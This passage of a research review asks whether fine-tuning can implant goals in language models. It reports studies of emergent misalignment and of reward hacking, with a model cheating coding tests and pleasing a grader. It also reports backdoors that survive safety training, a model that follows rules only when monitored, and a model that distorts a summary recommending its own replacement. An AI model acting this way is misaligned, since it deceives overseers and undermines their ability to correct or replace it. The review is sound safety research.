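The effects of fine-tuning can spread far beyond the training examples, which suggests that it can teach more than narrow habits. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, in other settings, including models trained with reinforcement learning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

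Both teams were studying unintended side effects, but the mechanism is relevant to implanted goals. Wang and colleagues found features inside the model that correspond to misaligned characters, and one for a toxic character had the strongest influence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features in four open models. This made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to their normal rate of such answers. The leading explanation is that the model acquires these features during pretraining and fine-tuning amplifies them.

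That supports the idea that fine-tuning can draw on something the model already has. But it also supports the role-play view, because fine-tuning seems to amplify something more like a character than an aim. A model can give a malicious reply to an unrelated question without having a plan or trying to bring about a particular outcome.

Two other papers make a single new goal a less likely explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change is uneven across questions, and that the model's activations before fine-tuning help predict where it will be large. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct, which would account for part of the broad change.

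The changes can also be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's normal behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. An implanted goal that disappeared so easily would not be stable enough, although a more thoroughly trained one might last longer.

Beliefs that a model acquires from supervised training can be fragile in another way. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) took models that had learned beliefs from synthetic documents, and whose behaviour appeared to match them, and used reinforcement learning to train them on tasks where they could earn reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. This training made the models more misaligned despite the implanted beliefs. In a separate test, documents did influence the results of later training when they taught a new association instead of overriding an existing one. A preference for an invented company might therefore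 be easier to implant than an aim that conflicts with what a model has already learned.

### Pleasing someone whose wishes change

A direct test of the link is to change what the goal requires and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in the grid experiment. Supervised fine-tuning had taught one version to please users, another to please OpenAI's leadership, and the third to please the grader, the automated program that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

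The researchers then used further fine-tuning to change what the models had learned about each party's tastes. In one copy of a model, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. In another copy, the preferences were reversed. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better for the task. If R is the share of programs written in style f, the measure is

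gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the other style) − R(users prefer f, grader prefers the other style)

A model that wrote in style f out of fixed habit would use it equally often in both cases, so its gap would be zero. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points.

For one style choice in short programming tasks, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points, compared with 29 for the original model. That training couldn't have taught it the new preferences as habits, because it learned them only after the training ended. Supervised training had therefore strengthened a link between a general aim (pleasing the grader) and whatever now served that aim.

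The same measure allows a rough comparison with reinforcement learning. Another version of gpt-oss-120b, which had learned to cheat on coding tests to earn reward, had a gap of 83 points, almost equal to the supervised version's. But the supervised version had learned specifically to please the grader, while the other had only received reward when its solutions passed.

The evidence for flexible pursuit is still limited, because choosing a coding style takes no planning. The version trained to please users was also less consistent. When users and the grader disagreed, it favored the grader slightly on average in three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues suspect that their small amount of supervised training instilled "surface-level patterns rather than deep preferences".

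They also examined a real reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, using versions saved before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would help it finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what it had learned about the grader:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
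|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points, although nobody was trying to train the model to please a grader. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce such a link as a side effect, whereas the researchers deliberately trained it into the supervised versions. But this is a single run, with no equally long period of imitation for comparison.

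### Hidden behaviours that persist or adapt

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is often cited as evidence that a hidden goal can survive safety training. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), it showed that a backdoor, a behaviour set off by a particular trigger, can persist through such training. But those models had learned the deceptive behaviour from demonstrations, as Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues point out in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026). The result is therefore evidence that the behaviour is stable, but it doesn't show that a model would find a new means to the goal when the demonstrated one no longer worked.

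Lamerton and Roger used supervised fine-tuning alone to give models a narrow, selective hidden loyalty, which they place between a fixed-trigger backdoor and a general loyalty.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues come closer to testing whether a model can pursue an implanted goal by flexible means. They used supervised training to give the open model Kimi K2.6 the benign goal of helping as many people as possible over time. The model also learned how oversight works and came to value its own continued operation as a means of helping later users. Its training included no examples of behaving differently with and without oversight.

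The researchers then placed the model in tasks where a company rule prevented it from helping fully. In the sales task, for example, the rule required it to recommend an expensive plan to people who needed only the free one. Following the rule would hurt the current user, but breaking it under observation might lead the company to withdraw the model, and it could then help nobody. A model pursuing its implanted goal might therefore follow the rule when watched and break it otherwise.

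The team measured how often the model followed the rule when monitored and subtracted how often it did so when unmonitored, both before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded good work and compliance with the rule. Every case in that training was monitored, so the model earned no extra reward for behaving differently when unmonitored.

| Task | Monitored, before | Unmonitored, before | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
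|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the expensive plan | 9.9% | 0.0% | 10 | 95 |
| Skip code checks for free users | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1 | 61 |
| Withhold answers on certain topics | 19.4% | 1.4% | 18 | 43 |

The figures after reinforcement learning are averages over four runs, which varied widely. In the code task, one run that stopped early had a gap of only 2 points.

Supervised training alone sometimes produced flexible pursuit of the goal. In the sales task, an automated judge attributed 71% of the monitored cases in which the model complied, or about 7% of all monitored cases, to the aim of staying available to help people. In its written reasoning for one of these cases, the model weighed the harm of overcharging a customer against the loss to future visitors if the company withdrew the model, although no training example had taught it to follow a rule for that reason.

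The small gaps between monitored and unmonitored compliance before reinforcement learning don't necessarily mean that the goal had little influence. The model rarely followed the rules even when monitored, so the gaps couldn't be large. In the sales task, the gap was as large as the 9.9% monitored compliance rate allowed. Reinforcement learning made the model comply much more often when monitored, but much of that compliance did not carry over to unmonitored cases.

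The gap alone, however, doesn't show that a model has a goal. Before reinforcement learning, a comparison model without the implanted traits had a gap of 35 points in the sales task, while the model with the goal had a gap of 10. The judge attributed most of the comparison model's compliance to rule-following. After reinforcement learning, the comparison model showed no dependence on oversight in two tasks and only some in the third, which was again due to rule-following. The supervised traits therefore seem necessary for the effect, though the comparison model had also received much less fine-tuning.

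After reinforcement learning, the motive in the model's written reasoning usually matched the one its behaviour suggested. In every task, reasoning about oversight as a means to an end accounted for compliance in at least 92% of monitored cases, up from between 2% and 26% before reinforcement learning. The researchers haven't yet checked their automated classifiers against human judgements, so these percentages are less reliable than the measurements of the model's behaviour.

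The behaviour also carried over to new tasks. A model trained by reinforcement on one of the three tasks showed a gap on the other two that averaged 42 to 92 points, depending on the pair of tasks. It also responded to information about monitoring presented in a different form. But all three tasks involve the same basic conflict between a company rule and a user's needs.

An unfamiliar test from other researchers gave a different result. The model had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. Before reinforcement learning, it omitted or distorted that recommendation in 13% of cases, while the original model never did. Removing the parts of the prompt that gave it a reason to protect itself hardly changed this rate. It usually cited disruption to the executives it served as its reason, so the distortion wasn't clearly a means of staying in operation. Reinforcement learning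 lowered the rate to between 4.5% and 11%, although it had strengthened the behaviour in the familiar tasks.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues reproduced the full result on one other model and part of it on a second, but not on the Nemotron models. They measured the effect of adding reinforcement learning but did not compare it with an equal amount of further imitation training. Their results show that reinforcement learning can greatly strengthen behaviour that supervised training has made possible, but not whether more supervised training could have done the same.

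### From moves and rhymes to goals

Training by reward is not necessary for planning, since the tree network and the base language models that prepare for a rhyme both learned without rewards. Anyone who argues that imitation can't produce goal pursuit has to rely on one of the other two requirements, or on the difference between planning a line of verse and planning a longer course of action.

Extending the evidence from rhymes to Brightwell's sales assumes that the planner can work towards a state of the world. The tree network's target is a node on its path, and Haiku's is a word in the line it is writing. Sales lie outside the text, so the assistant would have to predict how a timetable affects visitors and how visitors affect sales. Its world model would also have to stay reliable in situations unlike the training data. The championship Othello network showed that success in ordinary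 situations doesn't guarantee this.

Another premise is that the model will pursue the goal without being reminded of it. Unlike a path-finding task or a couplet, the trade fair instructions would contain nothing that points to the target. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to use implanted knowledge in a task, even when they could state it accurately if asked. An assistant might similarly describe its loyalty to Brightwell in conversation but ignore it while writing a timetable.

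The apparent foresight of chess networks is weaker evidence than it seems that supervised data alone could produce flexible pursuit of an implanted goal. The aim is the same in every ordinary game, so a network never has to represent winning as one possible goal among several. It could instead encode that aim in thousands of preferences for particular moves. Even if the network looks ahead, it may have no separate representation of the goal that fine-tuning could replace.

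Nobody has demonstrated a full search within one forward pass of a network trained by imitation, but this doesn't rule out flexible pursuit, because an assistant can also work in writing. The Countdown networks did so when searching, and Kimi K2.6 did so when weighing the consequences of breaking a rule. The limits of a single pass matter more for a model that pursues a goal without writing its plan down. The clearest unwritten plans in language models extend over one line of verse, which is far less planning than rearranging a trade fair would take.
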